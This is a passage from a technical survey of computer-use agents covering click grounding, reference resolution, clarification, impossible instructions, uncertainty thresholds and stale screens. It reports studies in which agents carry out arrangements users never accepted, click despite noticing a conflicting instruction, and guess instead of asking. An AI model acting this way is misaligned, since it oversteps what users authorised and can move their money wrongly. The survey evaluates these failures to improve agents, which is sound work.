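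Higher resolution, finer scores and a crop around the first guess can all help correct a click that lands just outside the right control. But if the model has mistaken the card limit for the transfer amount, a closer view of the card limit will only help it click there more accurately. The model needs a better description of the target, or candidates from other parts of the screen. Jandial and colleagues' results include such a case. When they cropped the screenshots around the target, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's clicks for the same control lay closer together, partly because a crop leaves less room for them to spread out, but its miss rate rose from 20.6% to 33.2%. Agreement among a model's clicks is therefore weak evidence that it has found the right control.

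A more informative score would record what lies under each missed click. This takes little extra work on web pages, because browsers can report which element is at a given point. A click on blank space usually wastes one step, but if the agent hits the button that sends the money before the amount has changed, it transfers 25 euros instead of 40.

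## Working out what the user refers to in conversation

In conversation, people say "that one", "text her" or "go back to the previous tab" instead of naming the target, as they would in "click the Amount field". Before the agent can look for a control, it has to work out what they mean, a task researchers call reference resolution. The screen may not show enough to do this. "The previous tab" could mean the tab to the left of the current one or the tab the user was reading a minute ago, and a screenshot shows only the order of the tabs.

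### Choosing from a list of candidates

*ReALM* (Moniz, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) turned reference resolution for a voice assistant at Apple into a multiple-choice question for a language model. The candidate answers came from three places. Some were on the screen, such as a phone number on a web page. Others came from the conversation. If the user says "Call Mom" and then "Text her", "her" is the contact from the first request. The rest came from background processes, such as an alarm that has started ringing.

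A separate program finds the candidates and writes each one as a numbered line with its type and details. It shuffles the lines so the model can't learn to favour a position in the list. Option 0 means none of them fits. For on-screen candidates, the program also rebuilds the page as plain text. It sorts the items from top to bottom and left to right, puts items at about the same height on one line, and marks the candidates with their numbers. The model can then resolve "the phone number at the bottom-right" from the text alone. It answers with one or more numbers, and the answer counts as correct only if the whole set is right.

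The largest ReALM model, with 3 billion parameters, was right on 93.0% of on-screen references and 97.9% of conversational ones. GPT-4, which also received a screenshot for the on-screen questions, scored 90.1% and 97.0%. Apple's earlier system, which Ates, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) describe in *MARRS*, scored 83.5% and 92.1%. That system rated each candidate separately by category, location and text, and kept those above a threshold. ReALM's model receives all the candidates together and can compare them.

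These scores cover a narrow task. The on-screen candidates were phone numbers, email addresses and physical addresses, with no icons or buttons, and the model could choose only from what the first program had found. A current computer-use agent can read the screenshot and the conversation together, without a separate list of candidates, but it still has to choose which item the user means.

Suppose the bank's transfer form is open and contains a payment of 30 euros to Robert. The user asks about the standing order to Anna, and the agent replies that it is 25 euros a month. A podcast is playing in the background. The user then says "raise it to 40". In a simplified version of ReALM's format, the candidates are:

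0. None
1. Type: transfer | Payee: Robert | Amount: 30 euros
2. Type: standing order | Payee: Anna | Amount: 25 euros a month
3. Type: podcast | Volume: 30%

All three values can go up to 40, so the verb doesn't narrow the choice. The transfer is in front of the user, but the standing order came up in the last exchange, and "it" often refers to something just mentioned. Most people would probably choose 2. "Raise this to 40" would make the transfer more likely, and "raise hers to 40" would leave only Anna's standing order.

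The model could also answer "1, 2", but that answer has two possible meanings in ReALM's data. For "make it brighter", the correct answer includes a settings entry and a smart-home device because both are relevant. For "play it", it includes every song and video on the list, though the user presumably wants only one. A program that receives "1, 2" can't tell whether to change both amounts or find out which one the user meant.

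### Acknowledging, asking and repairing

People settle such cases by talking, using moves that researchers call grounding acts. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three kinds. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. A clarification question checks what the speaker meant ("Did you mean Anna's standing order?"). With a follow-up question, the listener takes the meaning as understood and asks for more information ("From which month?"). One way to tell the two kinds of question apart is to put "OK" in front. "OK, from which month?" sounds natural, while "OK, did you mean Anna's standing order?" sounds odd.

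In a repair, a speaker corrects a misunderstanding. In an example from Ates and colleagues, the assistant gives the population of Australia and the user replies "I meant Austria". Their system rewrites the correction as a complete question, so the rest of the assistant can answer it without referring to the earlier conversation.

Someone has to notice a misunderstanding before anyone can correct it. In one of the Ubuntu support chats that Sarkar and colleagues studied, a helper wrote "try" before a command. The other person typed "try" into the terminal along with the command and got an error saying the command didn't exist. GPT-4o failed to identify this as the cause of the confusion. Misunderstandings occurred in 64% of the chats that made no progress and 53% of those that solved the problem. The difference is modest, and difficult problems could cause both the misunderstandings and the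 lack of progress.

Shaikh and colleagues compared how often people and GPT-3.5 use grounding acts, and concluded that language models presume common ground instead of building it. They took 300 conversations from language lessons, emotional support and charity fundraising. At each turn of the teacher, supporter or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and machine versions. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one. In the emotional-support chats, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. The supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

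They partly blame preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate more highly, but one of their comparisons is less clear-cut. After such training, the open model Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions (16.0% of messages, down from 20.0%) but acknowledged more often (19.1%, up from 12.1%), and the margins of error overlap. When they added a prompt to encourage grounding, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, far more often than people did, but its clarification questions still didn't come where people asked theirs.

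### Who does the clarifying in real use

GPT-3.5 is long outdated, and an emotional-support chat differs from a request to change a payment. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined how people use assistants for their own purposes by labelling logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant.

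Users of the AI systems asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2%. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. The models tended to cover several possible meanings at once, and 45% of their turns contained more than the user had reasonably requested. Users corrected or reworded an instruction in about 23% of their turns with the AI systems, compared with 7% with a human assistant. In WildChat, a turn was more likely to signal a misunderstanding straight after another such turn (30%) than at the start of a conversation (12%).

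The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, so the models' 2% rate doesn't show that they ask less than a person would in the same position. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the users had different tasks. In the logs, people talking to a model do most of the work of avoiding and correcting misunderstandings.

The same team built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the message alone, whether the user would go on to correct, clarify or extend the exchange. They kept the messages it predicted correctly and with the most confidence. Depending on the prediction, the assistant should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random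 choice. The models were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% otherwise, because they almost always just answered.

Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when an added prompt told it to ask a question whenever a forecast called for one. This result is probably inflated, because a forecaster of the same kind had selected the test messages. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many users would be content with a direct answer. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and none was shown an interface, where it might have found some of the answers without asking.

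### Requests about things the user can see

Newer agents still rarely ask what the user means, even when they can see what the user sees. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EgoUseBench*, where the user wears a camera, as in smart glasses, and refers to things nearby. The agent receives the video along with a screenshot and accessibility tree of a simulated Amazon, YouTube or Google Maps page. For example, it might have to find the candy "right next to" a blue bag and add it to a shopping cart.

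The team ran 200 tasks in several versions. In one, the agent received a text description of exactly what the user wanted. In another, it received the user's original words and live video, and the request or the scene could change while the agent worked. Six models averaged 86.1% with the full text and 63.4% with live video. The best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 94.0% with the full text and 87.0% with live video.

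The table shows why four of the models failed, in the runs where a model or a human reviewer could identify the cause.

| Cause of failure | Full text (82 failures) | Live video (260 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an item that didn't match the request, or rejected one that did | 90% | 43% |
| Misread something visible in the video | 0% | 13% |
| Settled on an unclear referent, or followed an outdated request | 0% | 35% |
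| Failed to make or check the change on the website | 10% | 9% |

In 112 of the 800 live-video runs (14%), the agent failed to match the request to an item. The third row combines two faults, so it doesn't show how often agents pursued a target after the user had changed the request. A narrower count covers 149 runs, across six models, in which the agent had already satisfied the original request when a new instruction or new visual evidence called for a change. In 42 of those runs (28%), the agent never reached the revised goal.

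Often the agent understood the new request but left the old choice in place. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 73.5% of 98 tasks when the user changed the request while it was working, but on only 53.1% when the change came after it had finished. In 20 of the 26 tasks that it completed only when the change came early, it found everything the new request called for after the late change, but also left something extra. In one, the agent had already saved a lesson on ironing a T-shirt when the user asked instead for a tutorial on operating the iron. It saved a suitable tutorial but left the lesson in the list. At the bank, an agent that made the same mistake would respond to "actually, send it to Anna instead" by scheduling Anna's payment without cancelling the one it had already scheduled to Robert.

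Twenty-eight of the tasks contained a deliberately ambiguous reference, which the agent could resolve by asking a question. Over 168 live-video runs, the six models asked three times in total. In the candy task, there was a different brand on each side of the blue bag. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which side the user meant and added the correct brand to the cart. Three other agents added the same brand without asking and received the same score.

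Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 successes by the four strongest models on these tasks. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two interpretations still called for different items. The four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs, so their guesses did better than random choice between two items. However, the user can't tell a lucky guess from an informed choice, and the benchmark's main score counts both as successes.

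### Agreements that have to last

Users sometimes refer to something from an earlier session. When a user says "same as last time", the agent depends on what its memory system kept, usually short notes instead of the full conversation. A note such as "raise Robert's payment to 40 each January" may leave out whether the user agreed to the increase.

A different team, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with 160 invented scenarios. In each, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches from now on. In one version of the history the user accepts, and in another the user moves on to something else. Other versions leave out the proposal, revise it or limit its scope. Each history has 18 sessions over several months, followed by an event to which the arrangement would apply. The agent should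 act if the user accepted the proposal and ask if the user ignored it. The main score, sensitivity, counts a pair of histories only if the agent gets both right:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ(accepted) · sᵢ(ignored)

where each s is 1 for the correct action and 0 otherwise. An agent that always acts, or always asks, scores zero.

Four small, fast models with four memory systems scored between 0.00 and 0.23. Compressing the history can't be the only cause of these low scores, because the same models scored between 0.03 and 0.14 with the complete history. In 71% of the errors with the complete history, the agent had the relevant evidence but chose wrongly. LangMem's errors arose most often when it wrote its notes (46%), while A-Mem's arose most often when it retrieved them (55%).

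Adding more memory sometimes led to more errors. When the researchers added the text of past proposals to the notes of one system, Mem0, the model Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 53% of the ignored proposals, up from 26%. Labels that recorded whether the user had accepted each proposal helped much more, raising the sensitivity of DeepSeek's model from 0.07 with unlabeled proposals to 0.41. The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals that these agents kept, they stored between 86% and 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

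The proposed remedy is a ledger that records who suggested each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The agent checks the ledger before any consequential action. With LangMem and Qwen3.8-Flash, the ledger raised sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.51 and cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%. Real users often agree less explicitly than the users in these scenarios. In WildChat, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly. The tested agents treated implicit acceptance much like silence.

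### What a question costs

Agents that asked more would have avoided some of these errors, but each question takes the user's time. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of acting on the wrong referent, and c the cost of a question. If the answer always settles the matter, it is worth asking when

(1 − p) · L > c

Suppose p is 0.7 for "raise it to 40", a question takes 15 seconds, and correcting the wrong payment takes ten minutes. Guessing then loses three minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the only doubt is which of two speakers to turn up, and a mistake takes five seconds to correct, guessing with the same p loses 1.5 seconds on average, so the agent should act without asking. The rule depends on a reliable estimate of p, which the agent may not have. It also leaves out harms other than lost time, such as users revealing private information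 in their answers.

Questions can also change how carefully people check the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people evaluated an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a person who preferred to install the lock without help might get a plan for doing so. But the lock would arrive in two weeks, and the brief required installation within one.

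| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and faulty recommendations, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general without making them worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Fewer people noticed the errors after answering questions (40% versus 50%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

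The effect was stronger when the assistant had asked about the part of the plan that contained the error. People accepted 60% of those faulty recommendations, compared with 43% when the assistant hadn't asked about that part. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once they have answered a question about it, or may see their own preference in the recommendation and look no further. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might check more carefully with their own money at stake.

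Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system run extra checks on the parts of an answer related to its questions. If the agent asks which payment to raise and the user answers "Anna's", the reply identifies the payment but doesn't give the start date or show whether the account can cover the increase. The agent should check both before saving, because the user may now be less likely to check them.

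## Missing targets and uncertain clicks

An agent that looks for the Amount field on the bank's home page, where there isn't one, may click the search box instead.

The way grounding models are trained makes such a click likely. Every screenshot in the usual training data contains the target, so there are no examples where the right answer is not to click. Scoring doesn't discourage guessing either. Under the box rule, a refusal always scores zero, while a blind guess can score one by luck. ScreenSpot-Pro contains no missing targets, and when Phoulady and Phoulady tested GroundCascade on OSWorld-G, they left out that benchmark's 54 absent-target cases.

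*T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to turn video tutorials into training data for agents, attributes clicks on absent targets to layout priors. These are expectations about where things usually are, for example that a close button is near the top right corner. The wrong coordinates would then become training labels for the next model. To prevent this, the T2T system has Qwen3.7-Plus examine the whole frame again, with a prompt stating that the target is probably missing, and give coordinates only if it still finds the target.

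### Absent, hidden, contradictory or hard to find

An agent may fail to find a control for several reasons, and each calls for a different next step.

| Situation | Example at the bank | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The home page has no Amount field | Open the transfer form |
| Hidden | The field is further down the page or behind a dialog | Scroll, or close the dialog |
| Contradictory | "Press Cancel to send the payment" | Stop and ask the user |
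| Hard to find | A tiny pencil icon opens the field | Zoom in |

A single screenshot often can't separate the first two. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, allow for this when they define hallucination in agents that operate interfaces. An action a counts as hallucinated if the model prefers it to the best action a* and it is worse by more than a tolerance δ:

π(a | s) > π(a* | s)  and  Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

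Here s is the information the agent has, and Q is the expected result of taking an action and then continuing as well as possible. The best action therefore depends on what the agent could observe. An agent that opens the wrong menu while looking for a hidden field may have chosen reasonably, but one that clicks blank space as if the field were there has hallucinated a target. Jin and colleagues list this error as "element existence". They rely on human experts who see only what the agent saw, because nobody can compute the best action exactly.

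### Tests where the right answer is not to click

OSWorld-G has 564 instructions for ordinary desktop screens. The target is visible for 510 of them, and the other 54 can't be carried out, for example because the control doesn't exist. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that many models refused none of the 54 in the original tests. Jedi-7B refused 7.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the most, at 38.9%.

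MEGA-GUI adds a separate check before grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the screenshot and the instruction and outputs only whether the instruction can be carried out on that screen. Kwak and colleagues tried several prompts and also enlarged the screenshot.

| Version of the check | Impossible instructions caught | Possible instructions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasons first, then yes or no | 72.2% | 9.9% |
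| The same, with the screenshot enlarged twofold | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasons first, and "yes" if there is any sign that it is possible | 68.5% | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement over 38.9% came with the plain yes-or-no question, so asking whether the target exists before asking where it is seems to help. Kwak and colleagues chose the last version because it interferes least with valid requests. But the differences in the middle column are small, and catching 37 of 54 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 79%.

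About a tenth of OSWorld-G's instructions are impossible, but the share could be much lower in ordinary use. If it were 1%, the version with the enlarged screenshot would catch 78 impossible instructions in every 10,000 and reject about 525 possible ones. The last version would catch about 69 and reject 327. If errors were independent, about half of 20-click tasks would still include at least one false alarm with the last version. False alarms at this rate are tolerable if the agent responds by taking a new screenshot or scrolling, but not if it abandons the task.

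Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VenusBench-GD*, built a larger test with 900 refusal items. They took instructions that matched a control and changed its type, text, position or appearance until nothing on the screen fitted. The prompt told the model to output the point [-1, -1] if the task was infeasible. Three of the models they tested are the ones from GUI-Perturbed:

| Model | Basic grounding | Correct refusals |
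|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no special training on interfaces | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 59.1% | 0.2% |
| GTA1-7B | 64.9% | 0.0% |

The two specialised models are better at finding controls and almost never refuse. Holo1.5-72B, which scored highest on basic grounding at 85.2%, also never refused. Zhou and colleagues call this overfitting, which fits the explanation from training data. The required format may also be part of the cause, since a refusal counted only if the model wrote it exactly as prescribed, and a model trained to write ordinary coordinates may never produce [-1, -1]. *LookAgain* (2026) avoids this problem by giving its grounding agent a separate tool for reporting that an instruction doesn't apply, where it can also explain why.

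A refusal score is also hard to interpret without the score on possible instructions, because a model that refused everything would get 100%. GPT-4o correctly refused 43.0% of the impossible instructions but found only 6.6% of the basic targets. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly refused 78.1% and found 75.8% of the basic targets, so it can't have been refusing indiscriminately.

### Agents that notice the problem and click anyway

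Newer models have the same weakness when nobody tells them to look for impossible instructions. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of conflict. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as a request to click a delete button to save a file. Others didn't fit the screen, such as a request for the red button when every button was blue. The correct response to both was to end the task. GPT-5 did so for 4.4% of the self-contradictory instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 31.5%. The table gives the results for conflicts with the screen.

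| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to check feasibility first | Check plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 48.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 42.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% | 36.6% | 71.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 1.9% | 4.0% | 66.6% |

Huang and colleagues call the fault over-compliance and describe two forms. Some agents never check whether the instruction makes sense, while others mention the conflict in their reasoning and click anyway. The second form may explain why prompting UI-Venus-1.5-8B to check first helped so little.

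Steering changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researchers compared pairs of possible and impossible instructions to find a direction in these activations that separates the two. They found a second direction that separates ending a task from clicking. When the activations point far enough in the "impossible" direction, the software adds the second direction to them, which pushes the model towards stopping. Performance on possible instructions fell by 1.0 point for Qwen3-VL-32B and 3.2 points for UI-Venus-1.5-8B.

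This works only for models whose internals the developer can access. The calibration pairs came from the same benchmark as the test, and other models had written all the conflicts in it. Real users' mistakes may be harder to detect. Ending the task also isn't always the best response. If the only Save button is blue and the user asked for the red one, many people would want the agent to ask them about it or just click the blue button. An agent that scrolled down to look for a red button would have failed the test.

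*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents explore before they decide, but through software functions instead of screenshots. Each of its 60 test pairs has one request and two versions of the environment, only one of which allows the agent to fulfil it. With a basic harness, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stopped in 61.7% of the impossible versions and completed 68.3% of the possible ones. The researchers then had the harness revised repeatedly, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic, in response to failures on other tasks. The two rates rose to 83.3% and 76.7%, so abstention (declining to act, or asking, when the target is absent or the evidence is too weak) improved without reducing task completion. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, still failed at least one version in 30.0% of pairs with the basic harness.

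### SafeGround: accepting a click only when repeated answers agree

Those tests ask whether the target exists. A harness can also estimate how likely a proposed click is to be wrong and carry out only the safer ones, an approach called selective prediction. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, do this without access to the model's internals:

1. The harness runs the model ten times on the same screenshot and instruction, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. It picks one of the ten as the proposed click.
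2. It divides the screen into small patches and records the share of the clicks that fall in each. It drops any patch with no more than 30% of the busiest patch's share and joins neighbouring patches into regions.
3. Each region gets a score S, the average share of its patches. Dividing each score by the sum of all M scores gives proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, from the strongest region down.
4. Three measures of scatter go into one uncertainty score U.

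The measures are

TA = 1 − (S₁ − S₂)/S₁

IE = −(1/log M) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

CD = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

U = 0.6·CD + 0.2·IE + 0.2·TA

TA is high when the two leading regions are nearly tied. IE, the entropy, is high when the clicks are spread evenly over the regions, and CD is high when no region dominates. If six clicks land in one patch of the Amount field and four in one patch of the search box, U is about 0.62. When there is only one region, CD and IE are zero and TA is the larger of 0.1 and 1 − S₁. Ten clicks in the same patch therefore give U = 0.02, the lowest possible score.

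The harness accepts a click if U is at most a threshold τ. To set τ, the developer needs a calibration set, a collection of examples with known targets. If a candidate threshold accepts n of them and X of those are wrong, then

coverage = n / N  and  error rate among accepted clicks = X / n

where N is the size of the set. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 clicks, the harness accepts 700, and 35 of those are wrong. Coverage is 70% and the error rate among accepted clicks is 5%. If 800 of the 1,000 proposals were correct, the harness has also held back 135 good clicks.

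An observed rate of 5% doesn't guarantee 5% in future, because the calibration set may have been lucky. SafeGround therefore uses a cautious upper estimate, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest true error rate R at which a result as good as the observed one would still have at least a probability δ:

R⁺(τ) = max { R : Pr[ Bin(n, R) ≤ X ] ≥ δ }

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent clicks that each go wrong with probability R. SafeGround sets δ to 0.05 and picks the largest τ for which R⁺(τ) is no higher than the chosen limit α. With 35 errors in 700 accepted clicks, the bound is about 6.6%, so this threshold would satisfy a limit of 7% but not 5%. To meet a 5% limit, at most 25 of the 700 could be wrong. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the limit is unattainable.

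The guarantee is slightly weaker than it looks because the proof treats the threshold as fixed in advance, while the procedure tries every candidate and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Trying many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Even so, in experiments over 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro into calibration and test examples, average error rates stayed below the chosen limits for all six models.

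However, even the strictest limit in the main comparison allowed 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong, and GTA1-7B couldn't meet any limit below 46%. The models were right only about half the time to begin with. The method was more useful for deciding when to call a second model. Holo1.5-7B alone found 52.4% of the targets, and Gemini 3 Pro alone found 53.3%. When the harness kept Holo1.5-7B's low-scatter clicks and sent the rest to Gemini, the pair found 58.7%.

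The method also assumes that the calibration examples and later requests are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A redesigned site or a new version of the model breaks this assumption, as would calibrating on design software and then working on a bank's site. The limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted clicks, so the rate can be much higher on the button that sends money than on menus.

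*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests a related guarantee. It draws a circle around each click, sized on calibration data to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, the circles contained the centre 88.4% of the time, a small shortfall that the paper attributes to a mismatch between calibration and test. For the open models, the circles needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels on that benchmark. A circle that size covers much of the screen, so it does little to locate the target.

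### Ten clicks on the wrong button

If all ten samples land on the same spot of the Cancel button, U is 0.02, the same as if they had all landed on one spot of the correct control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scatter is less informative for models whose answers hardly vary.

Kwak and colleagues describe a model that kept returning the same wrong coordinates on a crowded screen. Another had apparently learned that three dots mean "settings" and chose them even where the program used a gear. GroundCascade counts such errors by checking whether a model's full-screen click agrees with its zoomed-in click, rather than by comparing repeated samples. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the two clicks agreed for 1,191 targets and disagreed for 390. The model was wrong on 9.8% of the targets where they agreed and 40.3% of those where they disagreed. Agreement therefore helps identify correct clicks, but 117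 of the 274 errors occurred when the clicks agreed. In 72 of those 117, the whole target was inside the enlarged crop and the model still clicked something else.

For some models, agreement among samples is almost useless for detecting wrong clicks. Kumar and colleagues measured how well different scores separate wrong clicks from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a random wrong click gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the best score based on agreement among five samples reached 0.505. A small classifier that read the same model's internal activations reached 0.889, so the activations contained information about many of the model's errors even though its answers didn't vary. SafeGround's own score, with ten samples, ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for one version of GUI-Actor.

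Developers can't read the activations of closed models, and the best substitute differs between models. On the same benchmark, asking for a stated confidence worked well for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.856) but less well for GPT-5.4 (0.711 at best). The ranking of methods on the open Qwen model barely correlated with their ranking on the closed models (0.08 on average). Developers therefore have to test the candidate methods on the model their agent will use.

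Confident errors don't necessarily break SafeGround's guarantee. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration clicks have the lowest uncertainty score, and 80 of those are wrong. Any threshold that accepts any clicks accepts all 800, so the error rate is at least 8%. If the limit is 5%, the procedure correctly reports that it can't be met.

The guarantee fails when the calibration set lacks the kind of error that occurs in use, and a set drawn from ScreenSpot-Pro contains no missing targets. Suppose a harness accepts 70% of clicks when the target is present, and 5% of those accepted clicks are wrong. Suppose also that 50 of every 1,000 requests name a missing control, and that the model always clicks the same substitute, as it might with the search box on the bank's home page. The harness accepts 665 clicks on requests whose target is present, about 33 of them wrong, and all 50 clicks on requests whose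 target is missing. The error rate among accepted clicks rises to 11.6%.

Adding impossible instructions to the calibration set would reveal this problem but not solve it. A separate check for the target's presence could catch some of these clicks before the harness measures scatter. A second model can also help if it tends to make different errors from the first. In GroundCascade, disagreement with another model separated wrong clicks from right ones better than disagreement between one model's two views (AUROC 0.807 versus 0.718).

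## Screens that change before the agent acts

An agent can click the right point in a screenshot and still hit the wrong control, because the page may have changed since the harness captured the screenshot. The agent is then relying on stale state, which is an observation or stored record that no longer matches the interface when the agent acts.

### The gap between screenshot and click

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed the gap between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Most of it is the time the model takes to answer. Capturing a screenshot takes about a third of a second, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast agents run. The harnesses in that study also wait two seconds after every action,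 but this doesn't widen the gap because they take the next screenshot after the wait.

Suppose the bank lists two standing orders, Robert's above Anna's, each with its own Edit button. The agent has to change Anna's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The harness captures the screen. Robert's button is 420 pixels from the top and Anna's is 480. |
| 2.0 s | A late-loading banner appears above the list and pushes both buttons down by 60 pixels. |
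| 6.4 s | The model settles on a click at 480, where Anna's button was. |
| 6.5 s | The click reaches the page and opens Robert's standing order. |

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) use the same four events (observation, change, decision and receipt) to explain why a faster model doesn't always solve the problem. In this timeline, a second screenshot at six seconds would have shown the banner in time to correct the click. If the banner had loaded at 6.45 seconds, the decision would already have been final, and only delivering the click faster could have helped. An agent can also miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two screenshots, or click correctly after the page has logged the user out.

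In one test, the model Qwen3.8-27B had to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels a second. It hit the balloon in every trial when the interface paused until the model answered, and in none when the interface kept running, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

Ordinary desktop screens also change, though less than this. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, ran an agent on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, and classed 17.4% of its actions as stale. They inferred this from changes on the screen, so the figure may include some harmless actions. When they cut the rate to 8.3%, the share of tasks completed rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. Most stale actions on these tasks were probably harmless or easy to recover from, unlike a stale click on a button that sends money.

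### Moved, updated or expired

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, distinguish three kinds of change. In the first, the layout moves, as when an advertisement loads late, a cookie notice covers a button or a carousel turns to its next picture. In the second, the layout stays the same but a value changes. For example, a user asks for a ticket at no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding to buy. In the third, something expires, such as a one-time login code.

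They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built to change in these ways and on five real sites, including Amazon and Yahoo Finance. Three of the agents choose a control by its identifier in the page's structure, and the other seven click at coordinates. The table shows the number of failures.

| Change | Three agents using identifiers | Seven agents using coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Layout moved | 0 of 15 | 35 of 35 |
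| Value changed | 21 of 21 | 49 of 49 |
| Item expired | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 |

The purpose-built pages changed on a schedule, so these figures don't measure how often such changes happen in normal use. Some cases are also very strict. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if the share price moved after it read the price but before it reported it, which could happen to a person too. Xu and Jiang and colleagues show that attackers can exploit the delay between reading the screen and acting.

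The first row shows the advantage of identifiers. When the agent selects Anna's Edit button by identifier, the harness looks up the button at the moment of the click, so it finds the button even if the banner has moved it. If the button is gone, the action usually fails instead of clicking something else. How the agent clicks matters more than what it reads. Midscene, one of the seven, receives the page's structure but still clicks at coordinates, and it failed all five layout cases.

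An identifier that means only "the second Edit button" will point to the wrong button if a new standing order has appeared at the top of the list. The harness in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) guards against this by checking the control's identity immediately before the action. If the control is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the harness rejects the action instead of looking for a control with a similar name. For clicks at coordinates, it checks that the windows are arranged as they were at the time of the screenshot. This check would detect a new window over the browser but not a new banner inside the bank's page, which doesn't change that arrangement.

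Identifiers don't help with the cases in the other two rows. When the price changes to $700, the Buy button is still the right button, but the user no longer wants the agent to press it.

### Looking again just before the click

A harness can check for changes at the last moment. Xu's version, called PUSV, takes a second screenshot just before each click and makes three comparisons:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the same square in the first screenshot, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. A score below 0.92 stops the click.
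2. It compares the rest of the screen and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have become clearly lighter or darker.
3. It compares the lists of open windows and stops the click if a new window has a title containing a word such as "alert" or "warning".

After a mismatch, the agent can observe the screen again and choose a new action. In 180 trials, a window or banner appeared on the screen during the gap, and PUSV stopped the click every time. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without such a change, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. The check added less than 0.1 seconds per click. In another 45 trials, the page changed with no visible sign, and PUSV stopped only one click, which was triggered by unrelated flicker in the browser.

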